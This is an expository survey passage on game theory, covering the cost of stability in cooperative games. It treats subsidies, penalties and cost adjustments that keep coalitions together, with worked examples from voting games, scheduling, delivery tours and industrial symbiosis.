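The coalitions' values often follow from much less information than a full list. In a weighted voting game, n weights and a quota determine what every coalition earns. For the farmers who share a delivery vehicle, the distances between the farms and the client determine the cost of every tour. A regulator would like to compute the subsidy from such a short description without listing every coalition.

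### Finding the most aggrieved coalition

A computer can solve a linear program without listing every constraint, as long as it can find a violated constraint whenever one exists. Suppose the regulator proposes a payoff for each player, and a routine finds the coalition that would gain most by leaving. If that coalition would gain nothing, neither would any other, so the proposal is stable. Otherwise, that coalition's constraint rules out the proposal and any other that pays its members too little. If the regulator first offers each of the three firms 13/6, i and k would gain 2/3 by leaving, so the next proposal has to give them at least 5 between them.

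The ellipsoid method does this systematically. It starts with an ellipsoid, a region shaped like a stretched ball, large enough to contain any stable payoffs within the budget, and tests the payoffs at the centre. If some coalition would gain by leaving, the method uses that coalition's constraint to cut away at least half of the region, then encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. It repeats this until it either finds stable payoffs or shrinks the region so far that none can exist. The number of steps is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that if the routine for finding the most aggrieved coalition takes polynomial time, so does deciding whether a given subsidy is enough. But that routine may have to search an enormous number of coalitions.

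### A hard question about voting weights

Bachrach and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given subsidy stabilises a weighted voting game is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem in coNP is coNP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

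To prove that a subsidy is too small, it is enough to list at most n coalitions with balanced weights whose weighted total value exceeds the money available. Proving that a subsidy is large enough is harder. Even if the regulator is given a stable division, checking that no coalition would gain by leaving is also coNP-complete.

The hardness proof starts from a known hard problem called Partition, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers that add up to 2K can be split into two parts that each add up to K. The numbers become voting weights, the quota is K and the subsidy is (K − 1)/(K + 1). The players then have 2K/(K + 1) in total, which is just under 2.

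If the list splits evenly, two separate coalitions can each earn 1, so the players need at least 2 and the subsidy is too small. If it doesn't split evenly, no coalition weighs exactly K, so every winning coalition weighs at least K + 1. Paying each player their weight divided by K + 1 then gives every winning coalition at least 1 and uses exactly the money available. Any algorithm that decides whether the subsidy is enough can therefore solve Partition.

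For example, with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1, K is 4 and the subsidy is 3/5, which is too small because 3 + 1 and 2 + 2 both reach the quota. With weights of 3, 3 and 2, K is again 4, but the weights can't be split evenly, so payments of 3/5, 3/5 and 2/5 are stable.

In these games the subsidy is enough exactly when no two disjoint coalitions can both win, which is also the condition for superadditivity. The proof therefore does not show the problem is hard for a regulator who already knows the voting game is superadditive.

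### Small weights, rounding and a simple rule

The difficulty comes from weights with many digits. If the weights are small, we can find the most aggrieved coalition with a table. Its entry for i and w is the lowest total payment to any group of weight w drawn from the first i players. We fill the table one player at a time, because the lowest-paid group of weight w either leaves out the new player or adds that player to the lowest-paid group with the remaining weight. The payoffs are stable if every group that reaches the quota receives at least 1. For 100 players with a total weight of 5,000, the table has 500,000 entries.

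For large weights, Bachrach and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within any margin the regulator chooses, such as 1%, of the smallest subsidy. Its running time is polynomial in the number of players, the number of digits in the weights and the inverse of the margin. It rounds payments up to multiples of a small unit, so that a similar table can be indexed by payments instead of weights. Rounding adds a small fixed amount to the subsidy. The addition is also small in percentage terms, because a voting game that needs any subsidy needs at least 1/n.

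The approximation is consistent with the hardness result. When K is a million, the subsidies required in the two cases of the Partition proof differ by only about 0.000002, which hardly matters to a regulator.

An even simpler rule pays each player their weight divided by the quota q, up to a maximum of 1. Every winning coalition then receives at least 1, and the total is at most twice the smallest stable total. This bound holds because players who can win alone receive 1 each, as they must in any stable division, and the others can be sorted into groups by adding players one at a time until each group reaches the quota. Each full group weighs less than 2q, so the rule pays it less than 2, while stability requires at least 1.

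Some players may be left over, with a combined weight below q. Add them to one of the full groups. If the enlarged group weighs at most 2q, the rule pays it at most 2 and the same comparison holds. If it weighs more, divide it into the leftover players, the last player who joined the full group and the rest of that group. Any two of these three parts can win together, so stability requires at least 3/2 for the enlarged group, and the rule pays it less than 3. (If there is no full group, some player can win alone, and the leftover players add less than 1 to the total.)

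The rule can come close to this limit. If three players have a weight of 100 each and the quota is 101, it pays a total of about 2.97, although 1.5 is enough. The guarantee applies to the total payment, not to the subsidy. With weights of 3, 1 and 1 and a quota of 4, no coalition can win without the heaviest player, so no subsidy is necessary, but the rule pays out 5/4, which costs the regulator 1/4.

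### Superadditivity does not make the search easy

In *On the Complexity of the Core over Coalition Structures*, Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2011) study all games in which a computer can quickly work out the value of any one coalition. They show that deciding whether a subsidy is enough is coNP-complete, even if the game is superadditive.

In this construction, a dissatisfied coalition corresponds to a way of making a logical formula true. Each of the formula's m true-or-false variables has two players, one standing for "true" and one for "false". All 2m players together earn 2, and any group of more than m players earns 1/m per member. A group of exactly m players earns slightly more than 1 if it contains one player from each pair and the values they stand for make the formula true. Every other group earns nothing.

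Since any 2m − 1 players can earn 1/m each, only an equal split could be stable without a subsidy. An equal split pays m players exactly 1, so it fails if the formula can be made true. Deciding whether a subsidy is needed therefore means deciding whether the formula can be made true, which is a standard hard problem. The formula includes a variable that must be true, so any two groups that satisfy it share a player, which keeps the game superadditive.

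Without superadditivity, the regulator may also have to find the best coalition structure. Greco and colleagues show that computing the subsidy is then in a complexity class thought to be harder still. Checking whether a game is superadditive is coNP-complete in their setting, although in practice superadditivity often follows from the situation, because merged groups can usually act as they did before merging.

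### How much of a shared cost the players can cover

When players share a cost, a regulator can bound the subsidy without computing it. The argument uses the set cover problem, in which each package serves some of the players at a given price, and the aim is to serve everyone as cheaply as possible. For the three hospitals, the packages are the standard machine, which serves any two of them for $5 million, and the advanced machine, which serves all three for $9 million.

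If the hospitals could buy fractions of packages, half of each two-hospital package would serve everyone for $7.5 million. The integrality gap is the lowest cost with whole packages divided by the lowest cost with fractions, here 9/7.5, or 6/5. Bachrach and colleagues adapt a 1999 result by Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi to show that the share of the cost that players can cover is one divided by this gap, or 5/6 for the hospitals. This follows from linear programming duality, because the most that players will pay, if no group pays more than the price of a package that serves it, equals the cost of the cheapest fractional cover.

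A subadditive cost game is a set cover game if it is also monotone, meaning that adding players never lowers the cost. We can treat every coalition S as a package with price c(S). No combination of packages covers a coalition for less than its own price, because removing overlaps never raises the total cost, and neither does merging the resulting groups.

A greedy purchase then shows how much the players can always cover. Repeatedly buy the package with the lowest price per player not yet served, and charge each newly served player that price. The charges pay for serving everyone, so they add up to at least c(N). Now take any coalition S with k members. When the first of them gets served, S itself was available at c(S)/k per member, so that member pays no more than this. The next pays at most c(S)/(k − 1), and so on up to c(S) for the last. Together they pay at most

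c(S)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k).

Let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. If we divide every charge by Hₙ, no coalition pays more than it would alone, and the players still cover at least c(N)/Hₙ. Since Hₙ is at most ln n + 1, where ln is the natural logarithm, they can always cover at least

1/(ln n + 1)

of the cost. With 100 players this is about 18%, so the regulator might have to pay up to 82%. Bachrach and colleagues note that no substantially better guarantee is possible for large n. If the cost depends only on the number of players, the guarantee rises to 1/2 + 1/(2n − 2), always more than half. Subadditivity is essential to both guarantees. If the grand coalition costs 1 and every smaller group costs nothing, no player will pay anything.

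### Farmers who share a delivery tour

For delivery tours, the guarantee does not weaken as the number of farmers grows. Besson Niebles and colleagues describe a general method for finding such guarantees by replacing the real costs with lower ones that the players can share stably. If farmers pay no more than the lower costs, no group can save by leaving, and the subsidy only has to cover the difference between the real and lower costs of the grand coalition.

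One replacement for the cost of a group's tour is the cost of the cheapest road network that connects its farms to the client. The network never costs more than the tour, because a tour with one leg removed still connects all its stops. There is always a stable way to divide the network's cost. Driving along every road in the network twice, and skipping places already visited, gives a tour of all the farms, so the best tour costs at most twice as much as the network. The farmers can therefore cover at least half the cost of the best tour. This argument requires that distances are the same in both directions and that detours are never shorter.

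In 2013, Toriello and Uhan raised the farmers' share to two thirds of the cost by using a linear program instead of the road network, so the subsidy is at most one third. If a conjecture about that program's integrality gap is true, the subsidy is at most one quarter. The conjecture was still unproved when Besson Niebles and colleagues wrote in December 2025.

Their own proposal is a weaker form of stability, the semicore. It contains the divisions that prevent the two kinds of departure in their subsidy formula, by single players and by groups of n − 1. No farmer then pays more than a solo delivery would cost, or less than the amount they add to the cost of the tour (their marginal cost). Three neighbours in an association of ten could still set up their own round.

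The subsidy that achieves this weaker stability is never more than the largest marginal cost. Suppose the regulator pays the marginal cost of the farmer who adds most to the tour. The remaining bill equals the cost of the cheapest tour that serves n − 1 of the farmers, so no group of n − 1 could save by expelling the other farmer. If the farmers split the bill in proportion to their solo costs, none of them pays more than they would alone. The bound can be well above the subsidy needed. For the hospitals, the largest marginal cost is $4 million, while the subsidy they need is $1.5 million.

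Computing marginal costs requires finding several optimal tours, which is itself hard. For a quick estimate, Besson Niebles and colleagues show that the subsidy is also at most the average solo cost of all the farmers except the most expensive one. If four farmers would pay €40, €60, €80 and €200 on their own, the limit is €60. The association used these results in discussions with its local government, although its real deliveries involve several clients, limited vehicle space and fixed time windows.

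A subsidy large enough for the semicore can be far too small for full stability. In the seven-player projective plane, the groups with the most to gain by leaving have three members, but the semicore conditions cover only single players and groups of six. A subsidy of 1/6 therefore meets those conditions, while full stability requires 4/3.

### When only connected groups can leave

Limits on communication can make some coalitions impossible. If firms i and k can communicate only through j, they cannot leave as a pair, and an equal split of the 6 units is stable without a subsidy. For larger networks, the treewidth bound limits the ratio for the best coalition structure to one more than the treewidth.

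Meir, Zick and colleagues prove it with a payment scheme in *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks* (2013). They place the players in overlapping bags and arrange the bags in a tree, so that any two linked players share a bag and the bags containing any one player form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bag when the arrangement is chosen to make that bag as small as possible.

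Suppose every coalition earns 0 or 1. The scheme works from the ends of the tree towards a chosen root. When it reaches a bag whose branch still contains a winning coalition, it pays 1 to each remaining player in that bag and removes everyone in the branch. Any winning coalition that loses a member in this step includes someone who received 1, because a connected coalition cannot extend beyond the branch without passing through the bag. Each round pays at most k + 1 players and removes a winning coalition that shares no members with those removed in earlier rounds, which gives the bound. Meir and colleagues extend the bound to other games by splitting them into games of this kind. If the bags can form a single line, the bound falls to the pathwidth, which is one less than the size of the largest bag in the best line.

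In *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs*, Bousquet, Li and Vetta (2015) improve the treewidth bound by allowing two linked players to be in neighbouring bags instead of the same one. The ratio is now limited by the size of the largest bag in the best arrangement. They call this size the vinewidth, and it is never more than the treewidth plus one and can be about half as large.

| Network | Limit from treewidth | Limit from vinewidth |
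|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2 | 1 |
| Ring | 3 | 2 |
| Square grid with k rows | k + 1 | k |
| Everyone linked, n players | n | n/2, rounded up |

The vinewidth also equals the network's thicket number, a measure of overlapping threats. It is the largest number of players ever needed to include at least one from each coalition in a collection of connected coalitions, where every two coalitions share a player. If payments had to be in whole units, some game on every network would reach the vinewidth limit. With divisible payments, the worst ratio can be lower. When all 100 players are linked to one another, the vinewidth gives a limit of 50, but the √n bound gives 10. Bousquet and colleagues prove that the worst ratio grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the thicket number.

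### Networks where the computation is easy

Some networks allow so few coalitions that the regulator can list them all. A line of 100 players has 5,050 connected groups and a ring has 9,901. *Coalitional Stability in Structured Environments* (Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Jennings, 2012) shows that, on both networks, an algorithm can find a stable division or establish that none exists in polynomial time. A stable division always exists on a line but not always on a ring.

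A tree can have far more connected groups. If 99 players are linked only to a central one, any selection of them can form a coalition with the centre. If the game is superadditive, one stable division takes a player as the root and pays each player the value of their whole branch minus the values of the branches directly below them. This requires the value of only one coalition per player. For the line from i through j to k, with k as the root, it pays 0 to i, 4 to j and 2 to k.

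Without superadditivity, a tree still needs no subsidy for its best coalition structure, but finding that structure can be as hard as Partition. In an example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues, each outer player has a number, which the player can earn alone. A coalition with the centre earns the sum of its members' numbers, plus a bonus of 1 if that sum is exactly half the total. To find the best structure, the regulator must find an even split or establish that none exists. *Characteristic function games with restricted agent interactions* (Chalkiadakis, Greco and Markakis, 2016) is a longer study that also covers the cost of stability. According to Bachrach and colleagues, the cost of stability is easy to compute on trees and rings but hard on some other networks, and how hard depends on whether the game is superadditive.

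A low treewidth limits the subsidy but doesn't make it easy to compute. Greco and colleagues take any superadditive game and add two go-betweens who earn nothing. Each is linked to all the original players, who have no other links, so the treewidth is only 2. Any group can still leave by taking a go-between along, so deciding whether the game needs a subsidy is as hard as before.

A regulator who can afford to overpay can avoid solving that problem by paying each original player their stand-alone value and each go-between v(N) minus the sum of those values. By superadditivity, no group can earn more than its members' stand-alone values plus the amount paid to one go-between. Every group of two or more that includes an original player also includes a go-between, so nobody gains by leaving. The payments total at most twice v(N).

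## Charging leavers and paying stayers at the same time, 2018 to 2025

Suppose the mayor in the hospital example has only $0.75 million to spend, half the smallest subsidy that would work by itself. The mayor can also fine a pair of hospitals that buys its own machine, but by no more than $0.5 million, half the smallest fine that would work by itself. Together, the subsidy and the fine are just enough to keep the hospitals from splitting up. The hospitals pay $8.25 million of the $9 million, or $2.75 million each. A pair that left would pay $5 million for a standard machine and $0.5 million in fines, the same total as the $5.5 million it pays by staying.

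Liu, Qi and Xu (2018), in *Simultaneous penalization and subsidization for stabilizing grand cooperation*, worked out how much of one payment can replace the other. They write z for the penalty on leaving and ω for the subsidy to those who stay. Their penalty–subsidy function ω(z) gives the smallest subsidy that stabilises the grand coalition when the penalty is z. For each z it is the solution to a linear program:

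minimise x(N) − v(N), subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) − z for every coalition S other than N.

The payoffs x include the subsidy. When the players share a cost, the subsidy is c(N) − x(N) and the condition becomes x(S) ≤ c(S) + z.

Liu and colleagues describe z as a penalty on the players who leave, which could mean a charge on each of them. Qi, in *Cooperative Game Models for Scheduling Problems*, adds z once to the cost of each departing coalition, whatever its size. If each member paid z instead, there would be little to study, because the subsidy would fall by n for every unit increase in z in every game. This follows from the fact that each player's balanced weights add up to 1.

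For the three firms, adding the conditions for the pairs gives 2x(N) ≥ 13 − 3z, so

ω(z) = 0.5 − 1.5z, for z from 0 to 1/3.

With a penalty of 0.2, the regulator also needs a subsidy of 0.2, and the firms receive 2.4, 1.4 and 2.4. Although no firm pays the penalty, each unit of it lowers every firm's payoff by half a unit and saves the regulator the 1.5 units that the three firms lose in total.

### The shape of the curve

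At z = 0 the linear program is the one for the pure subsidy, so ω(0) is the cost of stability. The curve reaches zero at the smallest penalty per coalition that works without a subsidy, which defines the strong least core. At higher penalties the formula gives a negative subsidy, so a scheme for helping the firms can become a way of taking money from them. With a penalty of 1, the regulator could take 1 unit from the three firms every year they stayed together, and they would still have no reason to leave.

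Between the end points, the dual program gives the subsidy as

ω(z) = max [Σ λ(S)v(S) − z Σ λ(S)] − v(N),

where the maximum runs over balanced weights that put nothing on N. Each choice of weights gives a straight line in z, and only finitely many choices matter, those of the minimal balanced collections. The curve is the highest of these lines at each point. It is therefore convex and made of straight pieces, and it falls most steeply at the start. The first units of penalty save the most subsidy.

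The slope of each piece is minus the total weight Σ λ(S). The sum of λ(S)|S| is n, and a departing coalition has between 1 and n − 1 members, so the total weight lies between n/(n − 1) and n in every game. Raising the penalty by one unit therefore always reduces the subsidy by more than one unit, though in a large game it may be only slightly more.

If the game is superadditive, the upper limit falls from n to √n. The proof of the bound on the pure subsidy still works, because moving weight from two disjoint coalitions to their union also means the penalty is counted once instead of twice. The optimal weights are therefore on coalitions any two of which share a player, and these weights add up to at most √n.

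With three players, the only such collection is the three pairs, with a total weight of 3/2. The function is therefore a straight line with a slope of −1.5 for every three-player superadditive game with an empty core, including the hospital game and Qi's first example. In Qi's example, each job costs 10 alone, any two cost 14 together and all three cost 22, so the function is 1 − 1.5z, which reaches zero at z = 2/3.

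### Four jobs on one machine

Qi's next example has a curve with corners. Four players each have one job. The jobs take 5, 6, 7 and 8 hours and have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. A job's cost is its weight multiplied by its finishing time. A coalition runs its members' jobs one after another on a single machine, in the order that minimises their total cost. When all four players form a coalition, the jobs finish after 5, 11, 18 and 26 hours, and the total cost is 20 + 33 + 36 + 26 = 115.

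Any group that leaves gets its own machine. The jobs would cost 20, 18, 14 and 8 alone, or 60 in total, so this game is not subadditive. Qi finds that the smallest subsidy without a penalty is 55 and the smallest penalty without a subsidy is 19.5. Amar's formula for games of this kind also gives a subsidy of 55, which is 115 minus 60. It gives a charge of 55/4, or 13.75, if each departing member has to pay separately.

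Checking the minimal balanced collections for four players gives the whole curve.

| Penalty z | Smallest subsidy | Subsidy saved per unit of penalty | Departures that determine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 55 − 4z | 4 | all four jobs alone |
| 5 to 11 | 50 − 3z | 3 | 1 with 4; 2 and 3 alone |
| 11 to 19.5 | 39 − 2z | 2 | 1 with 3; 2 with 4 |

The last column shows why the corners occur. Players who leave together share one penalty, but they also share a machine, so some of them have to wait. While the penalty is below 5, waiting costs more than a second penalty, and the main threat is that all four players leave separately. As the penalty rises, leaving in pairs becomes the bigger threat. Two pairs pay only two penalties rather than four, so each further unit deters them less.

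In a superadditive game with four players, no piece could be steeper than −2. This example has two steeper pieces only because the players do better apart. A regulator that used them would preserve an arrangement that costs 55 more than the alternative, unless the example omits something important, such as the price of three more machines.

Qi also points out that, at every penalty level, when the regulator pays the smallest subsidy that works, each player belongs to at least one coalition that would exactly break even by leaving. If a player belonged to no such coalition, the regulator could charge that player slightly more and reduce the subsidy.

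### Tracing the curve without listing the coalitions

Liu and colleagues give one algorithm that constructs ω(z) exactly and another that approximates it. Both compute the subsidy for one value of z at a time, and convexity keeps the number of computations small.

The four-job example shows how an exact search can work. Solving the program at the two ends gives the lines 55 − 4z and 39 − 2z, which cross at z = 8, where both equal 23. Solving the program at z = 8 gives a subsidy of 26, so there must be another line between them, which the same solution shows is 50 − 3z. This line crosses the other two at z = 5 and z = 11. Solving the program at those points gives no subsidy above the lines, so the curve is complete after five solutions.

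If the regulator computes only the two ends, it knows that the subsidy at z = 8 is between 23 and 32.4. The lower bound is the height of the crossing. The upper bound is the height of the straight line joining (0, 55) to (19.5, 0), and it holds because the same mixture of two stable arrangements is also stable. If a margin of about nine units is acceptable, the regulator can stop there.

For a single z, Qi describes two approaches for games where a coalition's cost is the solution to a minimisation problem with whole-number variables. The first, a cutting-plane method, starts with a few coalitions and repeatedly adds one that would gain by leaving. The penalty doesn't make this search harder, because it is the same for every coalition and so doesn't change which one has the most to gain. The second approach rewrites the problem as a linear program that a computer can solve directly. Qi lists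 several scheduling games where the computation takes polynomial time, such as minimising the sum of finishing times on identical parallel machines.

Delivery tours are harder, because even the cost of one coalition's best tour can take too long to compute. Besson Niebles and colleagues recall that the core is never empty with five or fewer farmers if distances are the same in both directions, or with three or fewer if they are not, so only larger groups can have an empty core. For these, the regulator can use estimates, replacing the cost of every smaller coalition with a lower bound and the cost of the grand coalition with the cost of a tour it has found. Any penalty and subsidy that work with these estimates also work with the true costs, because leaving is at least as expensive as estimated and the best full tour is no more expensive than the one found.

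The road networks used earlier to bound the subsidy would provide suitable lower bounds, but Lagrangian relaxation often gives closer ones. It replaces the constraints that make a problem hard with penalties for violating them, then adjusts the penalties to make the bound as high as possible. The resulting curve lies on or above the true one, so the regulator may overpay but will not underpay.

The limits on the slope also help bound the penalty for these tours. The smallest subsidy needed never exceeds a third of the cost of the full tour, and the smallest penalty is always less than that subsidy, so a penalty of one third of the cost is always enough by itself.

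### Choosing a point

Every point on the curve keeps the players together, so the choice among them depends on what the subsidy and penalty cost the regulator. The regulator has to fund the subsidy, and raising public money usually costs more than the sum raised. A penalty that works collects nothing because no one leaves, but the regulator must still be able to detect a departure and impose the penalty, which may cost more when the penalty is larger.

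Suppose each unit of subsidy costs the regulator a, and being able to impose each unit of penalty costs b. The regulator then minimises aω(z) + bz. It should raise the penalty as long as the subsidy saved is worth more than the extra enforcement, that is, while the number of units saved exceeds b/a. For the four jobs, the best choices are:

| b/a | Penalty | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 19.5 | 0 |
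| 2 to 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 3 to 4 | 5 | 35 |
| above 4 | 0 | 55 |

The table lists only corners, and the three-firm curve has none between its ends. The regulator should therefore use only the penalty if b/a is below 1.5 and only the subsidy if it is above 1.5. In a three-player superadditive game with constant unit costs, combining the two is never strictly better than using one alone.

In larger games, the limits on the curve's slope are sometimes enough to find the cheapest option. If a unit of penalty costs no more to enforce than a unit of subsidy costs to raise, the pure penalty is cheapest in every game. If it costs more than √n times as much, the pure subsidy is cheapest in every superadditive game. With 100 players, computing the curve is useful only when a unit of penalty costs between about 1 and 10 times as much as a unit of subsidy.

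Mixtures become more attractive if large penalties are disproportionately hard to enforce, which seems plausible, since a firm has more reason to fight a large fine in court. Suppose a penalty of z costs the regulator 5z² and a unit of subsidy costs 1. For the three firms, the pure subsidy costs 0.5 and the pure penalty about 0.56. A penalty of 0.15 with a subsidy of 0.275 costs about 0.39 in total. A legal cap on penalties has a similar effect: the regulator goes up to the cap and pays for the rest. (Whether the firms believe that the regulator would impose the penalty is a separate matter.)

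*Incentives or Disincentives?* (Alexander, 2017) considers administrative costs that grow with the number of people a government rewards or punishes. A larger reward raises these costs because more people comply and collect it, while a larger punishment lowers them. In the coalition model, everyone complies at every point on the curve, so the regulator punishes no one and pays any subsidy to all n players. Only the pure penalty reduces the number of recipients, because even a small subsidy goes to everyone. If paying a small subsidy requires a new office, this may be a reason to choose the pure penalty.

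### Changing the costs themselves

Subsidies and penalties depend on who is in the coalition, so someone has to determine whether a group has left. A regulator can sometimes avoid this by changing prices that apply to everyone.

Qi gives a small example with jobs of 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours, where a coalition can use as many machines as it likes but pays 9.5 to activate each one. The cheapest plan for all four uses two machines and costs 38. The game is subadditive, since groups that merge can keep their separate machines, but its core is empty and the smallest subsidy is 0.75. If the regulator raises the activation cost to 10, the cheapest plan costs 39. The players will pay 38 of that, so the subsidy rises to 1. But the regulator also collects an extra 0.5 on each of the two machines, which covers the subsidy exactly. The four players can pay 6, 9, 11 and 12, which add up to the plan's original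 cost of 38.

The levy works because groups that leave also pay it. Every smaller coalition's cheapest plan uses one machine, so leaving costs an extra 0.5, which is also the smallest penalty that would stabilise the original game without a subsidy. The tax on members discussed earlier balances its budget in the same way, but this levy only requires the regulator to count machines.

Liu, Qi and Xu (2024), in *Stabilizing Grand Cooperation via Cost Adjustment*, go further and remove the subsidy as well. They change the cost coefficients that the game already contains, such as the price of serving a customer from a particular warehouse. The new coefficients have to meet three requirements:

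- the core is no longer empty;
- the way of cooperating that the regulator wants is the cheapest one for the grand coalition;
- the total cost that the players share stays within a range set in advance.

This is an inverse optimisation problem. It starts with a plan and looks for costs that would make that plan the best, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for the best plan given the costs.

A version of the three-firm game in which only pairs can trade illustrates the requirements. The pairs still earn 4, 5 and 4, but all three firms together earn only 5, since i and k trade and j is left over. The core is empty unless i and k earn at least as much as the other two pairs combined, and they now earn 3 less. To close this gap, the regulator can raise the value of ik, lower the values of ij and jk, or do both, as long as the changes add up to 3. If the total has to stay at 5, the whole change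 must fall on ij and jk. If it may rise to 6, the regulator can add 1 to ik and take only 2 from the others. The range in the third requirement therefore determines how much of the adjustment resembles a subsidy and how much resembles a tax.

Liu and colleagues prove that finding the best adjustment is NP-hard in general, so a fast method that always works is unlikely to exist. They give two algorithms and show that the best adjustment can be found in polynomial time for two types of game, weighted matching and facility location. In a weighted matching game, players form pairs, and each possible pair has its own value. In a facility-location game, players share the cost of opening facilities and being served from them, and a facility can serve any number of players.

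### Three ways to stabilise the same game

*Stable solutions of grand coalitions in unbalanced cooperative games*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Wu and colleagues, applies the different methods to one facility-location game with four players and four possible facilities. Each facility costs 10 to open. The cheapest plan opens two and costs 29 in total, but the players will pay only 26.5.

| Intervention | Players pay in total | A stable division |
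|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 2.5 | 26.5 | 5, 6.5, 8.5, 6.5 |
| Fine of 2 on any group that leaves | 29 | 4, 7, 10, 8 |
| Cost of serving player 2 from facility 2 raised from 1 to 100 | 29 | 3, 9, 13, 4 |

The fine is higher than necessary. In a four-player game, the curve falls by at least 4/3 per unit of penalty, so a fine of 1.875 is always enough to replace a subsidy of 2.5. The game is also subadditive, so the curve falls by at most 2 per unit, and no fine below 1.25 would work.

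Raising the cost from 1 to 100 has the same effect, the survey notes, as forbidding facility 2 to serve player 2. The total stays at 29 because the grand coalition has a cheapest plan that does not use this connection, which only groups that might leave would want. But the regulator has to find the right connection. Raising the cost of serving player 4 from facility 1 in the same way increases the amount the players will pay to only 28, so the core remains empty.

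Liu and colleagues describe subsidies and penalties as remedies applied after a game has turned out to be unstable, and cost adjustment as prevention. They argue that prevention is better for the players' motivation and gives the regulator control over the plan and the total cost. However, cost adjustment needs a game with suitable coefficients, such as one with delivery routes that a regulator can ban, whereas a subsidy works in any game. The model also leaves out the harm that a ban could do to people outside the game who use the same route.

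In their example, a ride-sharing platform can use all of these methods by giving some passengers discounts, fining drivers who cancel, limiting waiting times and changing its prices. They found no solution concept that combines payments with changes to the game, although Qi's machine levy already does this on a small scale by raising a price to finance a subsidy.

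## Favoured and forbidden coalitions: the industrial symbiosis model, 2018 to 2020

A regulator sometimes cares which firms work together for reasons other than their profits. Two factories may save money by exchanging a hazardous waste that the regulator would rather keep off the roads, while a larger group might be able to recycle everything. Yazdanpanah, Yazan and Zijm (2018), in *Industrial Symbiotic Networks as Coordinated Games*, proposed a model for such cases, which they later illustrated with the three-firm game. A policy labels each coalition as promoted, permitted or prohibited, and the regulator uses subsidies and taxes to make the promoted coalitions stable and the prohibited ones unstable. The regulator may therefore want to stabilise several small groups instead of the grand coalition, which is harder when the groups would profit from merging.

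### From two firms to three

In this model, the value of a coalition is the cost it saves:

v(S) = T(S) − O(S) if S has two or more members, and 0 otherwise.

T(S) is what the members would normally pay to dispose of their waste and buy raw materials. O(S) is what they pay to treat and transport the waste and to arrange the exchange.

Yazdanpanah and Yazan (2017), in *Industrial Symbiotic Relations as Cooperative Games*, give the example of a glass maker that pays 7 to dispose of glass powder and a ceramics maker that pays 11 for a material the powder could replace. Recycling and delivering the powder costs 15, so the two firms can save 3 in total. If they split the 15 equally, the glass maker pays 7.5 and is worse off. Any split in which the glass maker pays between 4 and 7 is stable. The Shapley value gives each firm half the saving, so the glass maker pays 5.5 and the ceramics maker pays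 9.5.

In these papers, "implementable" usually means that a coalition can divide its value by the Shapley value, which is taken as the fair division, and remain stable. Every superadditive two-firm game is implementable. For three or more firms, Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that a network is "not generally implementable", with the three-firm game as the counterexample. Some networks of this size are still implementable. For example, if the three firms saved 9 together, their Shapley value would be stable.

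A fair division requires a larger subsidy. A subsidy of 0.5 gives the three firms a stable division, but i and k would still gain by leaving if the firms used the Shapley value. Each unit of subsidy adds 1/3 to every firm's Shapley value, so the regulator has to pay 1 to raise the joint payoff of i and k from 26/6 to the 5 they could get by leaving.

Superadditivity is part of the model's definition and does not follow from the formula for v(S). It holds if firms that merge their networks can continue their earlier exchanges at no extra cost, but it could fail if coordinating a larger group costs more than the extra exchanges save.

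### Values written as if-then rules

*Marginal Contribution Nets* (Ieong and Shoham, 2005) introduced a way to describe a game without listing the value of every coalition. A marginal contribution net is a list of rules, each with a condition and a value. A coalition earns the sum of the values of the rules whose conditions it meets. If the rules are "a and b → 5" and "b → 2", player b earns 2 alone, and a and b earn 7 together.

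A condition can also exclude players, which sometimes makes the list much shorter. Suppose every coalition earns 1. With exclusions, n rules are enough for n players: player 1 → 1, player 2 without player 1 → 1, player 3 without players 1 and 2 → 1, and so on. Exactly one rule applies to each coalition. Without exclusions, the list would need a rule for every coalition.

The format makes the Shapley value easy to compute, because we can treat each rule as a small game and add up the results. Take a rule with value w that requires p players and excludes q others. A required player triggers it only by arriving after the other required players and before all the excluded ones, so each required player receives

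w(p − 1)!q!/(p + q)!.

Each excluded player receives −wp!(q − 1)!/(p + q)!, because the first of them to arrive may stop the rule from applying. The rule "i and j without k → 4" therefore gives 2/3 to i, 2/3 to j and −4/3 to k. Summing these amounts over all coalitions of the three-firm game gives the familiar 13/6, 10/6 and 13/6.

Questions about the core remain hard. Ieong and Shoham showed that checking whether a division is stable is coNP-complete. They did not know whether there is always a short proof that an empty core is empty, since a full list of balanced weights is exponentially long. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) took up this open question. A short proof always exists, because at most n coalitions need a positive weight.

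Yazdanpanah and colleagues chose this format because a regulator can write its subsidies and taxes as rules too. If ι(S) is the total incentive for coalition S, the regulated game has values v(S) + ι(S), and its rules are those of the original game plus those of the regulator.

However, their own translation of a game into rules is not compact. It has one rule for every coalition of two or more firms, which requires all of that coalition's members and excludes every other firm. Three firms need 4 rules, but 20 firms need 1,048,555. Computing the Shapley value takes time proportional to the length of the list of rules, so the translation does little to speed up the calculation when there are many firms.

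### Taxing everything that leaves

Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that suitable incentives always exist by constructing them with Algorithm 1. The algorithm leaves a rule unchanged if it applies to the grand coalition, N, and otherwise adds a tax equal to the rule's value. With one rule per coalition, every coalition except N then has a value of zero, so any division of v(N) without negative payoffs is stable.

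In their example, the policy promotes the coalition of all three firms, which would discharge no waste, and prohibits pairs and single firms, which would discharge hazardous waste. Algorithm 1 sets taxes of 4 on ij, 5 on ik and 4 on jk. A subsidy of 10 for the three firms, which they also mention, would work too. Both are examples of sufficient incentives, and neither is meant to be cheap.

| Intervention | Tax on ij, ik, jk | Subsidy | Shapley value (i, j, k) | Stable? |
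|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 4, 5, 4 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | yes |
| Tax on ik alone | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | yes, just |
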